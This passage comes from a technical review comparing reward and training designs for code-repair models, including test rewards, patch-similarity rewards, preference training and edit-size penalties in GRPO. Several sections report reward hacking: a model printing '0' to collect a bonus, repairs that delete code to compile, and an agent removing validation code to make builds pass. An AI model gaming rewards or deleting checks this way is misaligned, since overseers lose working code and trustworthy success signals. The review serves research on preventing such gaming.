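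*Agnostics* (2025) shows how a model can exploit even a small bonus. Qwen3-4B received a reward of 0.2 for a Lua program that ran without an error but gave a wrong answer, and 1 for a program that passed every test. During training, its reward from the bonus grew faster than its reward from correct programs. It often mentioned a "draft" and wrote a program that ignored the problem, such as one that printed "0". Models trained this way scored lower on the tests than one trained without the bonus.

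Printing "0" always earns a reward of 0.2. A real attempt earns 1 if it passes, 0.2 if it runs but gives a wrong answer, and 0 if it crashes. Printing "0" therefore has the higher expected reward whenever a real attempt is more than four times as likely to crash as to pass, which is plausible for hard problems in a language that the model knows poorly.

With compilation errors, getting the code to compile is the purpose of the repair, but the easiest way to do it is often to delete the offending code. Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *CCrepairBench*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to repair C++ programs that did not compile. To discourage deletion, they had a larger language model judge each repair as a genuine fix, a trivial deletion, an excessive modification or an invalid fix. Only a genuine fix could earn anything:

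```
R = 0.5 if the judge calls it a genuine fix
    + 0.5 if it is a genuine fix and also compiles
```

They also tried a version in which the judgement earned nothing and the model was left to maximise compilation:

| Training | Repairs that compile | Repairs judged genuine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 49.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 75.2% | 62.1% |
| Reward for compiling only | 97.0% | 0.9% |
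| Reward for a genuine fix and compiling | 81.9% | 70.8% |

With the compile-only reward, 96% of the successful compilations came from deleting code. This is worse than over-editing because the program loses functions that were presumably wanted. A compiler can't catch these deletions, but unit tests that called the deleted functions would have caught many of them.

A judge of this kind also supplied the final ratings, so the rise in genuine fixes may partly reflect the model learning to produce repairs that the judge rates highly. On 100 repairs that five experts had classified, the judge scored 0.602 on an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1. The experts scored 0.592 against one another. The judge's classifications therefore match the experts' about as closely as the experts' match one another, but the experts disagree a lot. The compiler is a more independent check, and the share of the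 model's repairs that it accepted rose by 18 percentage points after training.

An agent with access to a whole project can also remove the checks themselves. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair*, Zhu, Karpovich and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-32B to repair failed builds at LinkedIn, with a reward of 1 if the project built successfully. Their full system uses a language model to check that a repair hasn't reduced test coverage, but they replaced this with manual spot checks during reinforcement learning. After 1,000 training steps, the success rate on held-out problems had risen from 17% to 24%. When they extended training to 3,000 steps, success reached 65%, but the agent achieved this by removing validation code.

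### Regression checks

Another use of detailed test results is to compare them before and after the repair. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation*, did this in FixAudit, a system they released in April. It trains one model in two roles: a Fixer, which repairs programs, and an Auditor, which writes tests to expose their remaining bugs. The Fixer receives the problem description, a buggy program and one test that the program fails. Its reward in the first round is

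```
R = 1 if the repair passes that test and
      breaks no test that the buggy program passed
R = 0 otherwise
```

The regression check includes hidden tests, so the Fixer can't see everything it has to preserve. Returning the program unchanged earns no reward, because the given test still fails.

A pass/fail reward requires every test to pass, so it already rules out regressions on those tests. A separate check for regressions becomes useful when a reward also accepts incomplete repairs. Suppose a buggy program passes six tests out of ten, and a patch fixes three of the failures but breaks one test that used to pass. The patched program passes eight tests, so a reward equal to the share of tests passed would rise from 0.6 to 0.8, while a pass/fail reward would give the Fixer 0.

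The check detects regressions in behaviour that the tests cover, but it doesn't limit how much of the code changes. A complete rewrite that passes the given test and every test that passed before earns 1, the same as a one-word fix. The check can even give 1 to a rewrite that would earn 0 under a pass/fail reward. If the given test for closest_integer is 14.5, the faulty rewrite earns 1, because its failure on −15.5 isn't a regression when the buggy version failed there too. If the given test is −15.5, the same rewrite earns 0.

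The model may be under some indirect pressure to keep code that already works, because a rewrite has more chances to break something. The strength of this pressure depends on the tests and on how reliably the model can rewrite the program.

In the second round, the Auditor reads the repaired program and writes a new test that it expects the program to fail. This test may be wrong, so the Fixer uses it as a hint and doesn't have to pass it. The reward is again 0 for any regression. Otherwise, it is

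```
R = min(1, 0.1 × newly passed hidden tests)
    + 1 if the program now passes every hidden test
```

In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, the program must find the nearest integer that isn't on a list. The first repair raises the number of hidden tests passed from 10 to 13 out of 15, but the code still excludes zero. The Auditor writes a test whose answer is zero, and the Fixer changes `c > 0` to `c >= 0`. The program then passes the remaining two tests, which would give a reward of 0.2 + 1 = 1.2.

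A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved an average of 34.7% of problems across four competitive programming benchmarks. The same base model solved 13.4% with no special training and 14.6% when prompted to repair its own code using test feedback. CURE, which writes many programs and tests and picks the program that passes the most tests, solved 23.1%. The first-round Fixer alone, run for ten attempts, solved 26.3%.

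None of the published ablations (experiments that remove one part of a method) removes the regression check. The large improvement therefore shows that the whole system works, but not how much the check contributed.

### Tests that expose the bug

Hu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Repair-R1*, also combined repair with test writing, but their model writes the tests before it attempts the repair. A test is useful for diagnosis if the correct program passes it and the buggy one fails it. With n tests written, the reward for this part is

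```
R_test = (tests that the correct program passes
          and the buggy program fails) / n
```

For closest_integer, a test that expects 15 for an input of 14.5 counts toward the reward. A test that expects 15 for 15.3 doesn't count because both programs pass it, and a test that expects −14 for −14.5 doesn't count because its expected output is wrong. Submitting all three would earn one third of the full reward. The model could earn the full reward by writing only the first test, so the reward gives no incentive to find more than one way of exposing the bug.

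The reward for the repair itself is the share of tests passed, and a third reward covers the output format. All three have equal weight. To see what the test-writing reward adds, Hu and colleagues also trained models on repair alone:

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | CodeForces | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 75.0% → 81.3% | 62.7% → 66.2% | 44.1% → 46.7% | 41.8% → 39.9% |
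| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 79.5% → 85.7% | 68.9% → 69.7% | 52.3% → 53.9% | 47.8% → 50.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 84.8% → 86.6% | 70.8% → 72.0% | 51.8% → 54.2% | 51.5% → 51.7% |

Each cell gives the share of bugs repaired with the repair reward alone and then with both rewards. Adding the second reward helped in 11 of the 12 comparisons, by 2.2 points on average. The two largest gains were 6.25 points each, or seven of the 112 bugs in the HumanEval set. Rewarding test writing alone gave mixed results and sometimes made repair worse.

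These results fit the idea that a model repairs code better if it first works out what is wrong. Finding the fault first should also help it make smaller repairs, but the reward doesn't require them, so the model can write an excellent test and then replace the whole function.

### Credit for particular lines

All the rewards described so far give every token in an output the same credit. Rewards for particular lines are meant to assign credit to the lines responsible for the result.

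*RLTF* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to use more detailed rewards when training models to write programs. When a program crashed with an error that Python could trace to a line, it applied a penalty of −0.3 to the tokens on that line only. It multiplied this penalty by the ratio of the program's length to the line's length, so that a short line still had an effect. For some errors, such as exceeding the time limit, it penalized the whole program.

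The line-level penalty came on top of a reward for the overall result, which was 1 for passing, −0.3 for a wrong answer and −0.6 for most crashes. On APPS, a benchmark of programming problems, adding the penalty raised a 770-million-parameter model's pass rate from 1.37% to 1.41%, and its pass rate with five attempts from 3.50% to 3.67%. Adding a reward for the share of tests passed raised these rates to 1.45% and 3.78%. The gains are tiny and the model solved very few problems, so the results are weak evidence of how these rewards would affect current models.

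A crash also gives limited information about where the bug is, because the line that crashes may only be using a bad value set elsewhere. Many bugs never cause a crash. The program that overwrites its total instead of adding to it runs without crashing, so RLTF would have no particular line to penalise.

BoostAPR, from May 2026, applies line-level credit to patches. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BOOSTAPR*, first fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter code model on successful repairs, then trained two smaller models to provide the reward. The first reads a patch and predicts a score for it. Li, Wang and colleagues calculated the scores it learned from by applying and testing sample patches:

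```
target = a × (1 if the patch applies, otherwise 0)
         + b × share of tests passed
         − c × min(d × edit size, limit)
```

The letters a, b, c and d are fixed weights. The last term penalises large edits, up to a limit. The score model takes only the patch as input, not the bug report. This gave a higher pass rate than giving it both (40.7% against 39.4%). Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that the bug report lets the score model learn which issues are easy instead of which patches are good.

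The second model divides the predicted score among the blocks of changed lines. It gives block i a rating s_i and converts the ratings into shares:

```
share_i = exp(s_i / 0.5) / Σ exp(s_j / 0.5)
```

If a patch has two blocks with ratings of 1 and 0, the first gets 88% of the score and the second gets 12%. Unchanged context lines get none. The shares always add up to 100%, so this step divides the patch's score without changing the total.

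The effect of the line-level part is clear because the same model was also trained with the patch score alone:

| Benchmark | Patch score only | With line-level credit |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (Python projects) | 38.3% | 40.7% |
| Defects4J (Java projects) | 19.2% | 24.8% |
| HumanEval-Java (short functions) | 79.4% | 84.5% |
| QuixBugs (40 short programs) | 95.0% | 95.0% |

The 2.4-point gain on SWE-bench Verified is an average over three training runs. In one of them, line-level credit gained 30 solved issues and lost 18. Line-level credit also helped when the training algorithm was GRPO instead of PPO, adding 2.3 points on SWE-bench Verified and 3.7 on Defects4J. The patch score contributed more, since reinforcement learning with that score alone raised the pass rate on SWE-bench Verified from 23.4% to 38.3%.

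The labels used for line-level credit don't show which edits a repair needed, which limits their use against over-editing. If a training patch passed, every changed block in it was labeled as good. If it failed, the blocks that appeared in the error trace were labeled as bad, with rougher rules used when there was no trace. A passing patch that corrects a condition and also adds a needless check for None would therefore provide two positive examples. The model can learn from these labels that some kinds of change appear more often in successful patches, but not whether the patch would still work without the check, because nobody removed it and reran the tests.

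Better labels might improve the method. People agreed with 82% of the labels taken directly from error traces, but only 64% of those based on which function had failed. The gain on SWE-bench Verified was 3.6 points for issues resembling training examples with clear traces and 1.1 points for the rest.

### Rewards for the debugging process

A reward can also cover the steps a system takes toward a repair. In 2026, a student project at Stanford University tested this with a small controller that directed a code model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. At each step, the controller chose one of eight actions, such as editing the code, writing a test, running the tests or stopping. It could take up to 20 steps per problem.

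The students compared a sparse reward, a cost-aware reward and a shaped reward. The sparse reward was 1 if the controller stopped with the tests passing. The cost-aware reward subtracted a penalty for the tokens and test runs used. The shaped reward added bonuses and penalties for particular actions, including 0.02 for running the tests after an edit, 0.05 for each test that no longer failed and 0.10 for a new test that caught a bug.

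On 29 held-out problems, the sparse controller had a pass rate of about 74% and the cost-aware one 78%. The shaped controller solved none of the problems in any of its five training runs. It ran the tests on 31% of steps and chose to stop on 4%, compared with 8% and 19% for the cost-aware controller. It had learned to collect bonuses and put off stopping, even though stopping was the only way to earn the main reward. Four of the five runs had reached pass rates of around 80% or 90% on a smaller sample before they collapsed. The bonus for running tests applied only once after each edit, so the exploit must have involved more than repeating the same test run.

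This is weak evidence about training a code model. The controller had about 7,000 parameters, and training did not change the code model that wrote the edits. A single request to that model, without any controller, also had a pass rate of 79%. The experiment shows that one set of bonuses could replace the goal it was supposed to support, but not how such bonuses would affect the size of a model's edits.

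### The final program and the edit

Most of these rewards give more detail about the final program but don't measure what the model changed. A two-line fix and a complete rewrite that both pass every test earn the same score, whether the reward is the share of tests passed, the staged reward in *SecureCodeRL* or FixAudit's reward. FixAudit takes the buggy program into account, but only through that program's test results. Repair-R1 uses the buggy program to decide whether a new test is useful and doesn't measure how much of it the repair kept.

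The main exceptions are CCrepair's judge, which can reject a repair that compiles because it changes too much, and BoostAPR's size penalty, which lowers the score of a long patch that passes. But Sun and colleagues report only the share of genuine fixes, not how often the judge found excessive changes, and Li, Wang and colleagues don't test their reward without the size penalty. Their results therefore don't show whether either measure made the repairs smaller.

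## Learning from reference patches

Tests show whether a repair works, while a developer's patch shows which lines the developer changed to fix the bug and which they left alone. Researchers have used this information in training in different ways. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own patch, and the reward can depend on how closely that patch matches the reference. In supervised training, the model learns to predict the reference repair token by token. Preference training uses two repairs of the same program and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one.

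### A reward for resembling the developer's patch

Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, used reinforcement learning to teach a model to fix GitHub issues without running tests during training. They gathered public GitHub activity from 2015 to August 2024 and filtered it to about 11 million merged pull requests, leaving out the projects that SWE-bench uses. For training, they selected pull requests that changed program files and were linked to an issue reporting a bug.

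The model receives the issue and the full text of every file the developer changed, along with some related files the developer didn't touch. Wei and colleagues added the related files because, in earlier experiments without them, the model learned to edit every file in the prompt. It reasons about the problem and then writes its edits, each consisting of a piece of existing code and its replacement. A script converts the edits into a patch, and the reward is

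```
R = −1                              if the output has the wrong format
R = similarity(patch, reference)    otherwise
```

The similarity is computed with SequenceMatcher, from Python's standard library. It finds the longest run of text that the two patches share, then does the same with what remains on either side, and so on. If the shared runs contain M characters and the two patches contain T characters in total, the similarity is 2M/T. Identical patches score 1, and patches with nothing in common score 0. GRPO then compares 16 attempts at each issue.

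The main advantage is that the reward needs only text. Many old versions of projects come without a working test environment, and running tests for every attempt takes a lot of compute. Attempts at the same issue also rarely get identical scores, so GRPO can learn even when no patch in the group would pass the tests.

The disadvantage is that similar text need not do the same thing. Take the summing program again, where the reference repair is `total += x`. Comparing only the new lines gives these scores:

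| Replacement line | Works? | Similarity to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| `total -= x` | No | 0.90 |
| `total = total + x` | Yes | 0.67 |

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this may keep the model from exploring different fixes that work equally well.

The reward should discourage over-editing, because unnecessary code makes a patch longer without adding matches. A patch that contains the whole reference plus extra text three times its length scores 0.4. But the reward also favors copying a developer's unrelated changes. If half of the developer's patch has nothing to do with the bug, a patch with only the necessary half scores 0.67. Wei and colleagues measured whether the model's patches worked but not how large they were.

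The trained model, which started as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified. That figure involves writing 500 patches per issue and using tests to choose one of them, so it isn't comparable with the 42% that DeepSWE reached in single attempts. With 20 patches per issue, the model solved 33.6%. In a simpler comparison, each model received the right files and wrote one patch:

| Training | Correct format | Issues solved |
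|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| Supervised | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for an exact match | 94.2% | 29.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for similarity | 95.6% | 34.8% |

The exact-match version's average reward was still about zero at the end of training, so the model almost never reproduced a developer's patch and must have learned mainly from the penalty for bad formatting. Yet it solved 29.0% of the issues. Most of the improvement over the original model therefore seems to come from writing valid edits, with the similarity score adding about six points.

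### Finding the bug before repairing it

AdaPatcher, introduced in *Less is More* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), combines supervised and preference training. Each of its 52,168 examples contains a person's failed Python submission to a programming problem, a later submission by the same person that passed, and a test that the first one fails. Dai and colleagues kept only pairs with similar text, so that the second program was probably a repair of the first rather than a fresh start.

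AdaPatcher uses two models, the first of which finds the bug. A script runs the faulty program on the failing test and adds a comment to each line recording how the variables changed. The first model reads the annotated program and copies it out with a minus sign in front of every line that needs to change.

The second model reads the marked program and writes the repair. It first trains on correct marks, taken from the difference between the two submissions. It then also trains on marks that the first model predicted, some of them wrong, so that it learns not to change a line just because it has a minus sign.

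Finally, the second model learns to prefer smaller repairs. It writes several, and tests check them. Dai and colleagues then pair a correct repair that changes little with a repair that changes more. They train on these pairs with a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), whose loss is

```
loss = −log σ( β log[p(good) / p₀(good)] − β log[p(bad) / p₀(bad)] )
```

Here p is the probability that the model now gives to a repair, p₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, β is a fixed scale, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the good repair gains probability relative to the bad one. Unlike reinforcement learning, DPO needs no new attempts during training. The loss can also fall when both repairs become less probable, as long as the bad one's probability drops by a larger factor. AdaPatcher's variant, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty if the good repair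 becomes less probable than it was before this stage.

With CodeLlama-7B in both roles, AdaPatcher repaired 32.0% of the test programs, and 57.2% of the lines in its output came from the original programs. Ordinary supervised training achieved 28.1% and 51.2%. The preference stage contributed very little to this improvement, since without it the model repaired 32.1% of the programs and 56.8% of its output lines came from the originals. The stage mattered more for programs of over 20 lines, where it raised that share from 44.4% to 46.3%.

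Finding the bug first seems to matter more. When Dai and colleagues gave GPT-4o the lines that CodeLlama had marked, its repair success rate rose from 62.8% to 67.6% and the share of lines it kept rose from 27.4% to 48.7%, without any training of GPT-4o. This fits Ke and colleagues' suggestion that models make large changes when they haven't located the error. However, the marks may also work as an instruction about which lines to change.

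### Giving more weight to code that should stay

In ordinary supervised training, every token of the reference program counts equally, whether the developer changed it or kept it. PAFT, the method of Yang and colleagues, counts the kept tokens double. It first aligns the buggy and corrected programs with the same kind of matching that SWE-RL uses for its reward, but on tokens instead of characters. Tokens of the corrected program that fall inside a matching run get a weight of 2, and all others get a weight of 1:

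```
loss = Σ w_t × (−log p(token t)) / Σ w_t
```

In the summing program, the repair keeps 10 of the 11 tokens and changes one. The changed token would normally make up 1/11 of the weight on the corrected program, but with PAFT it makes up only 1/21. The lower weight is meant to make copying the default, so that the model departs from the original only where there is a strong reason to.

PAFT also trains the model to predict the prompt, which contains the buggy code, and presents examples with small edits before those with large ones. The training set has only 1,535 pairs of buggy and corrected programs. Yang and colleagues added the components one at a time to DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and tested it on the Java bugs in Defects4J. Edit distance is in characters and covers only repairs that passed:

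| Training | Pass rate | Mean edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 142.9 |
| Ordinary supervised training | 6.1% | 93.5 |
| Also predicting the prompt | 7.4% | 105.0 |
| Also starting with small edits | 8.3% | 111.2 |
| Also doubling the weight of kept tokens (PAFT) | 10.1% | 80.7 |

The first two additions raised the pass rate but made the edits larger. Doubling the weight raised the pass rate again and made the edits smaller than those from ordinary supervised training.

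On the same benchmark and with the same base model, AdaPatcher had a pass rate of 5.9%, hardly better than no training. PAFT also had a lower median edit distance, 42 compared with AdaPatcher's 61. But 79.3% of the lines in AdaPatcher's repairs came from the original code, slightly more than PAFT's 76.3%. The two methods solved different sets of bugs, which may explain some of the difference in edit size.

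The reduction in edit size also depends on the training settings. With a weight of 4 instead of 2, the mean edit distance was 106.9 and the pass rate fell to 8.2%. With a weight of 2 but no training on the prompt, the distance was 112.2, larger than with ordinary supervised training. Some of this variation could be noise, because there were so few successful repairs. The results for the other two models that Yang and colleagues trained are reassuring, though. Compared with ordinary supervised training, PAFT reduced the mean distance from 101.8 to 68.6 for Qwen3-8B and from 110.2 to 78.8 for OpenCoder-8B, and raised both pass rates by about three percentage points.

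Like SWE-RL, PAFT gives the model no credit for a good repair that differs from the single reference.

### Trimming a finished patch

A repair system can also write its patch in the usual way and then have a second model shorten it. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool called RECAP that does this. It takes the bug report, the relevant code and a finished patch, and returns a shorter patch. Its model, Qwen-3.5-27B, can be much smaller than the one that wrote the patch because it doesn't have to solve the problem from scratch.

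Luo and colleagues trained it on pairs of long and short patches. They took 1,227 pairs from AdaPatcher's data, where the target was the repair that kept more of the original code. Another 533 pairs came from commits that mixed a bug fix with unrelated changes, and for these the target was the fix alone.

They created the rest from developers' patches in SWE-bench's training set. A language model first picked out the concise patches. GPT-5.2 then made these longer while preserving the fix, for example by adding needless helper functions or rewriting whole functions. It also wrote ten patches of its own for each issue, and Luo and colleagues kept the longest. The developer's original patch was the target in both cases. In 328 further examples, the input and target were the same concise patch, to teach the model to leave good patches unchanged.

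Training starts with supervised learning, moving from single functions to whole repositories. The targets include step-by-step explanations, written by another language model, of how to shorten each patch. The partly trained model then trims some new patches to produce examples for direct preference optimization (DPO). When a trimmed patch is still longer than the developer's, DPO trains the model to prefer the developer's patch over it.

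Someone using RECAP can accept every trimmed patch, have a language model decide which patches are safe to trim, or keep a trimmed patch only if it passes the tests. Luo and colleagues tested the first option on patches from four repair systems, which had solved an average of 325 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified:

| Model doing the trimming | Issues solved after trimming | Lines changed, compared with developers |
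|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 293 | +37% |
| Supervised training only | 276 | +15% |
| Supervised training, then DPO | 332 | +4% |

Supervised training made the patches shorter but broke many of them. Adding DPO more than made up for the lost repairs and shortened the patches further.

Luo and colleagues attribute the benefit of DPO to the model learning not to cut too much. This doesn't quite fit their training data, because the bad examples were too long, not too short. The benefit may instead have come from the good examples, which were all working patches by developers, while many of the model's own attempts were probably broken as well as long.

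### Comparing the training methods

These projects used different models, data and tests, so their results don't show which kind of training works best. Zhu and colleagues compared the methods directly by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 4,141 Python programs, each with one to ten planted bugs. They tested it on 400 programs, first with bug types from its training and then with 20 new types, such as swapping `min` and `max` or `break` and `continue`.

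The supervised model learned to reproduce the reference repairs. For rejection sampling, the original model wrote eight repairs of each program, and training used the three smallest that passed. The DPO model trained on the same kind of sample but learned to prefer the smallest passing repair to the largest. The reinforcement learning model made 16 new attempts at each program and was rewarded for passing the tests, with a penalty on edit size.

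| Training | Pass rate, familiar → new bug types | Excess edit distance, familiar → new bug types | LiveCodeBench (32.6% before training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 93.2% → 45.8% | 0.002 → −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Rejection sampling | 78.2% → 78.0% | 0.100 → 0.107 | 25.7% |
| DPO | 75.2% → 78.7% | 0.021 → 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% → 78.2% | 0.046 → 0.050 | 33.2% |

Supervised training was clearly the best method on familiar types of bug, with the highest pass rate and almost no unnecessary changes. But its pass rate halved on new types, probably because the model had learned to undo a fixed set of changes rather than to find out what was wrong with a program. The model also became much worse at writing code from scratch, as the drop on LiveCodeBench shows.

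The supervised model's near-zero excess on new types of bug is averaged over only the roughly 183 programs it repaired, while the model trained by reinforcement learning repaired about 313. As a hypothetical example, if the reinforcement-learning model repaired the same 183 programs with no excess and 130 harder ones with an excess of 0.12, its average excess would be 0.05. That would look worse than the supervised model's average, even though the reinforcement-learning model did at least as well on every program.

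The pass rates of reinforcement learning and DPO on new bug types differ by only two programs in 400, but reinforcement learning had about half the excess. Reinforcement learning made more attempts per program, but that doesn't explain its lower excess. With eight attempts per program, the same number as the other methods sampled, it passed 76.3% of the tasks with an excess of 0.030.

DPO's results were less stable. In the one-bug version of the experiment, DPO had a smaller excess than reinforcement learning, 0.013 compared with 0.024, but its pass rate was only 64.0%. Reinforcement learning passed 75.3%, about the same as the untrained model. In the other experiment, DPO made larger edits than reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues also tried AdaPatcher's preference method, DPO-Positive, without its bug-finding stage. On the main test it passed 71.8% with an excess of 0.064, both worse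 than reinforcement learning.

### Does reinforcement learning generalise better?

Zhu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning generalises better than the alternatives. The large gap between it and supervised training is unlikely to be due to chance, but the experiment used only one 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and bugs inserted by a script. The methods also differed in learning rate as well as objective. The rate was ten times higher for the other methods than for reinforcement learning, and limited computing power prevented a thorough search for the best settings. With a lower learning rate, the model might have forgotten less during supervised training.

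SWE-RL provides some support from a different model family. After reinforcement learning on GitHub issues, Llama's score on HumanEval+ rose from 76.2% to 79.9%, while supervised training lowered it to 73.2%. On a set of mathematics problems, the score rose from 63.2% to 73.7% with reinforcement learning and fell to 54.0% with supervised training. Much of that fall was due to answers in the wrong format. Under more lenient marking, the supervised model scored 71.7%, slightly above the original's 70.9%. These tests measure general ability, not whether a model keeps its edits small on new kinds of bug.

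Yang and colleagues' results suggest that supervised training doesn't have to fail on unfamiliar programs. Their training pairs included edits of one to 119 lines, so a model couldn't do well by memorising a few rules. Even ordinary supervised training on these pairs raised all three models' pass rates by 2 to 8 points on HumanEval-Java, a separate set of short functions with bugs. Yang and colleagues also trained only small add-ons to the models' weights, which may have limited the damage to existing skills. The collapse Zhu and colleagues observed may therefore have more to do with imitating a narrow set of artificial bugs than with supervised training in general.

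## Rewards that penalise the size of the edit

A reward can also discourage rewriting directly, by paying less for larger edits. The simplest version subtracts a multiple of the edit's size from every test result:

```
R = test result − λ × edit size
```

A model can raise this reward by editing less, whether or not the repair works. Suppose all eight attempts at a hard bug fail, and one returns the program unchanged. The test results are equal, so their rewards differ only because of edit size, and GRPO reinforces the unchanged program most. A smaller λ doesn't help, because λ cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

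Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* when they penalised the length of a model's responses. At every penalty weight they tried, training shortened the responses quickly and performance fell sharply. BoostAPR's size penalty has the same form, although Li, Wang and colleagues capped it. The three rewards below use different methods to make the effect of size depend on whether the edit works.

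### EA-GRPO

EA-GRPO, the edit-aware version of GRPO that Ke and colleagues developed, gives a failed repair 0. A repair that passes gets

```
R_i = 1 − β × P_i     if at least a share α of the group passes
R_i = 1               otherwise

P_i = σ( (D_i − mean(D)) / std(D) )
```

D_i is the repair's edit cost, and the mean and standard deviation cover only the group's passing repairs. As in the DPO formula, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so an edit of average size has a P of 0.5 and a larger edit has a higher P. Ke and colleagues settled on β = 0.05 and α = 0.8. With eight attempts per program, the penalty then applies only when seven or eight pass. The reward needs no reference patch because it compares the attempts only with one another.

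Take a group of four in which every repair passes and the last one is a rewrite:

| Edit cost | P | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.983 | +0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.983 | +0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.979 | +0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.958 | −1.71 |

The rewards are all within 0.03 of one another, but GRPO magnifies the differences when it standardises them. The rewrite gets nearly the same advantage as a failed repair would in its place (−1.73). The weight β doesn't affect this, because it cancels in the same way as λ. Zhan and colleagues make this point about any extra term that GRPO standardises together with a test result that the whole group shares.

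EA-GRPO can therefore learn from some groups that have no effect on the update under a pass/fail reward. When Zhan and colleagues recalculated the rewards for one of their training runs, the share of such groups fell from 65% under a pass/fail reward to 48% under EA-GRPO. In most of the groups that still had no effect, every attempt had made the same correct edit and so earned the same reward.

The drawback is that the penalty does not reflect the absolute difference in size between edits. If seven of eight passing repairs change one line and the eighth changes two, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65. It would get the same advantage if it replaced the whole program.

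A single failure changes the result. Suppose six repairs pass with an edit cost of 0.1, a rewrite passes with 0.8, and one attempt fails. The small fixes get advantages of +0.39, the rewrite +0.31 and the failure −2.65, so training reinforces the rewrite almost as much as the fixes. β does matter in a group like this, and at 0.25 the rewrite's advantage would be about zero.

A heavy enough penalty can push a correct answer's reward below its group's average when other attempts fail. *DRPO* (2025) gives an example with a penalty on response length, in which three of six answers are correct. The penalty cuts the longest correct answer's reward from 1 to 0.2 and its advantage from 1 to slightly below zero. This can't happen under EA-GRPO's usual settings when an attempt fails, because a passing repair receives at least 0.95 and one failure in a group of eight keeps the mean at 0.875 or less.

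### Results with EA-GRPO

Each cell gives Ke and colleagues' result with plain GRPO and then their result with EA-GRPO:

| Model and language | Pass rate | fix_1@1 | At least one pass in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Python | 80.5% → 79.1% | 34.3% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 81.1% |
| 7B, Python | 89.8% → 91.2% | 47.4% → 81.6% | 91.9% → 93.2% |
| 3B, Verilog | 47.9% → 52.6% | 18.6% → 37.4% | 65.4% → 69.9% |
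| 7B, Verilog | 68.4% → 68.7% | 8.5% → 68.1% | 72.9% → 72.8% |

The 7B model on Verilog is the most extreme case. After EA-GRPO, 99% of its passing repairs changed no more lines than the reference, compared with 12% after plain GRPO. Its pass rate was the same after both.

These results also help to separate two explanations for why edits grow under a pass/fail reward, selection and drift. The penalty didn't lower the pass rate in three of the four rows, which favours drift. But in Zhan and colleagues' own EA-GRPO runs on newer models, the pass rate was about two points lower than with plain GRPO at 4B and five points lower at 9B, which favours selection.

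On Python, the 3B model's chance of at least one pass in ten attempts fell from 86.5% before any training to 81.1% after EA-GRPO. Ten attempts were then hardly better than one, so the model must have been making nearly the same repair, or the same mistake, every time. It could repair about 12 fewer of the 164 programs than it could after plain GRPO. EA-GRPO raised its chance of at least one *small* repair in ten attempts from 61% to 71%, so the programs it could no longer repair were probably ones it had repaired only with larger edits.

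On Verilog, the 3B model's edits improved much less than the 7B model's. About 71% of the 3B model's passing repairs were no larger than the reference, slightly below the 74% before training, so the penalty mostly stopped its edits from growing. The gate could be the cause, because it applies the penalty only when at least 80% of a group passes. A model that repairs only half of the programs may not often get the required seven passes out of eight.

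### Is the gate necessary?

Ke and colleagues say that if the threshold α is too low, the penalty reaches every group and the model neglects correctness. They tested several settings with the 7B model on Python:

| Gate (α) | Weight (β) | Pass rate | fix_1@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no gate) | 0.05 | 90.7% | 81.7% |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 91.2% | 81.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 88.8% | 77.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 85.1% | 80.3% |
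| No penalty | none | 89.8% | 47.4% |

At a weight of 0.05, removing the gate lowered the score by half a percentage point, which is less than one program in 164. The table doesn't support the paper's claim at its chosen weight.

This is probably because a weight of 0.05 is so small that correctness determines most of the advantage whenever any attempt in the group fails, with or without a gate. Suppose there is no gate, four of a group of eight attempts fail, and the four repairs that pass have the edit costs from the first example. The passing repairs get advantages of +1.02, +1.02, +1.01 and +0.96, and each failure gets −1.00.

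The gate may matter more with a heavier penalty. A gate of 0.5 with a weight of 0.2 gave a pass rate 3.7 points lower than a gate of 0.8 with a weight of 0.25. However, these differences could be quite noisy. With the gate at 0.8, raising the weight from 0.05 to 0.25 affects only the groups with exactly one failure, but the pass rate still fell by 2.4 points.

A gate cannot soften the penalty in groups that all pass, where it is strongest. Results from Li, Lou and colleagues suggest that this could be a problem. They tested an older penalty on reasoning length, which has the same formula as EA-GRPO's penalty but no gate. On MATH500, a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, plain GRPO scored 87.2%, while the penalised models scored 76.0% with a weight of 0.01 and 60.5% with a weight of 0.2. On the much harder AIME24 problems, both penalised models did as well as plain GRPO. We would expect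 this pattern if easy problems produce many all-passing groups, because even a tiny weight has its full effect in those groups. EA-GRPO did not harm the 7B model in this way, perhaps because an edit that is too small to fix the bug fails at once.

### Subtracting the excess

The reinforcement learning that Zhu and colleagues compared with supervised training and DPO used a different penalty, based on the reference repair:

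```
R = 0.1 − excess edit distance    if the repair passes
R = −0.2                          if it fails
```

A passing repair the same size as the reference earns 0.1. One with an excess of 0.3 earns −0.2, the same as a failure, and anything larger earns less than a failure. Zhu and colleagues state this threshold openly. Its effect is easy to see with the three-line program that should add up a list:

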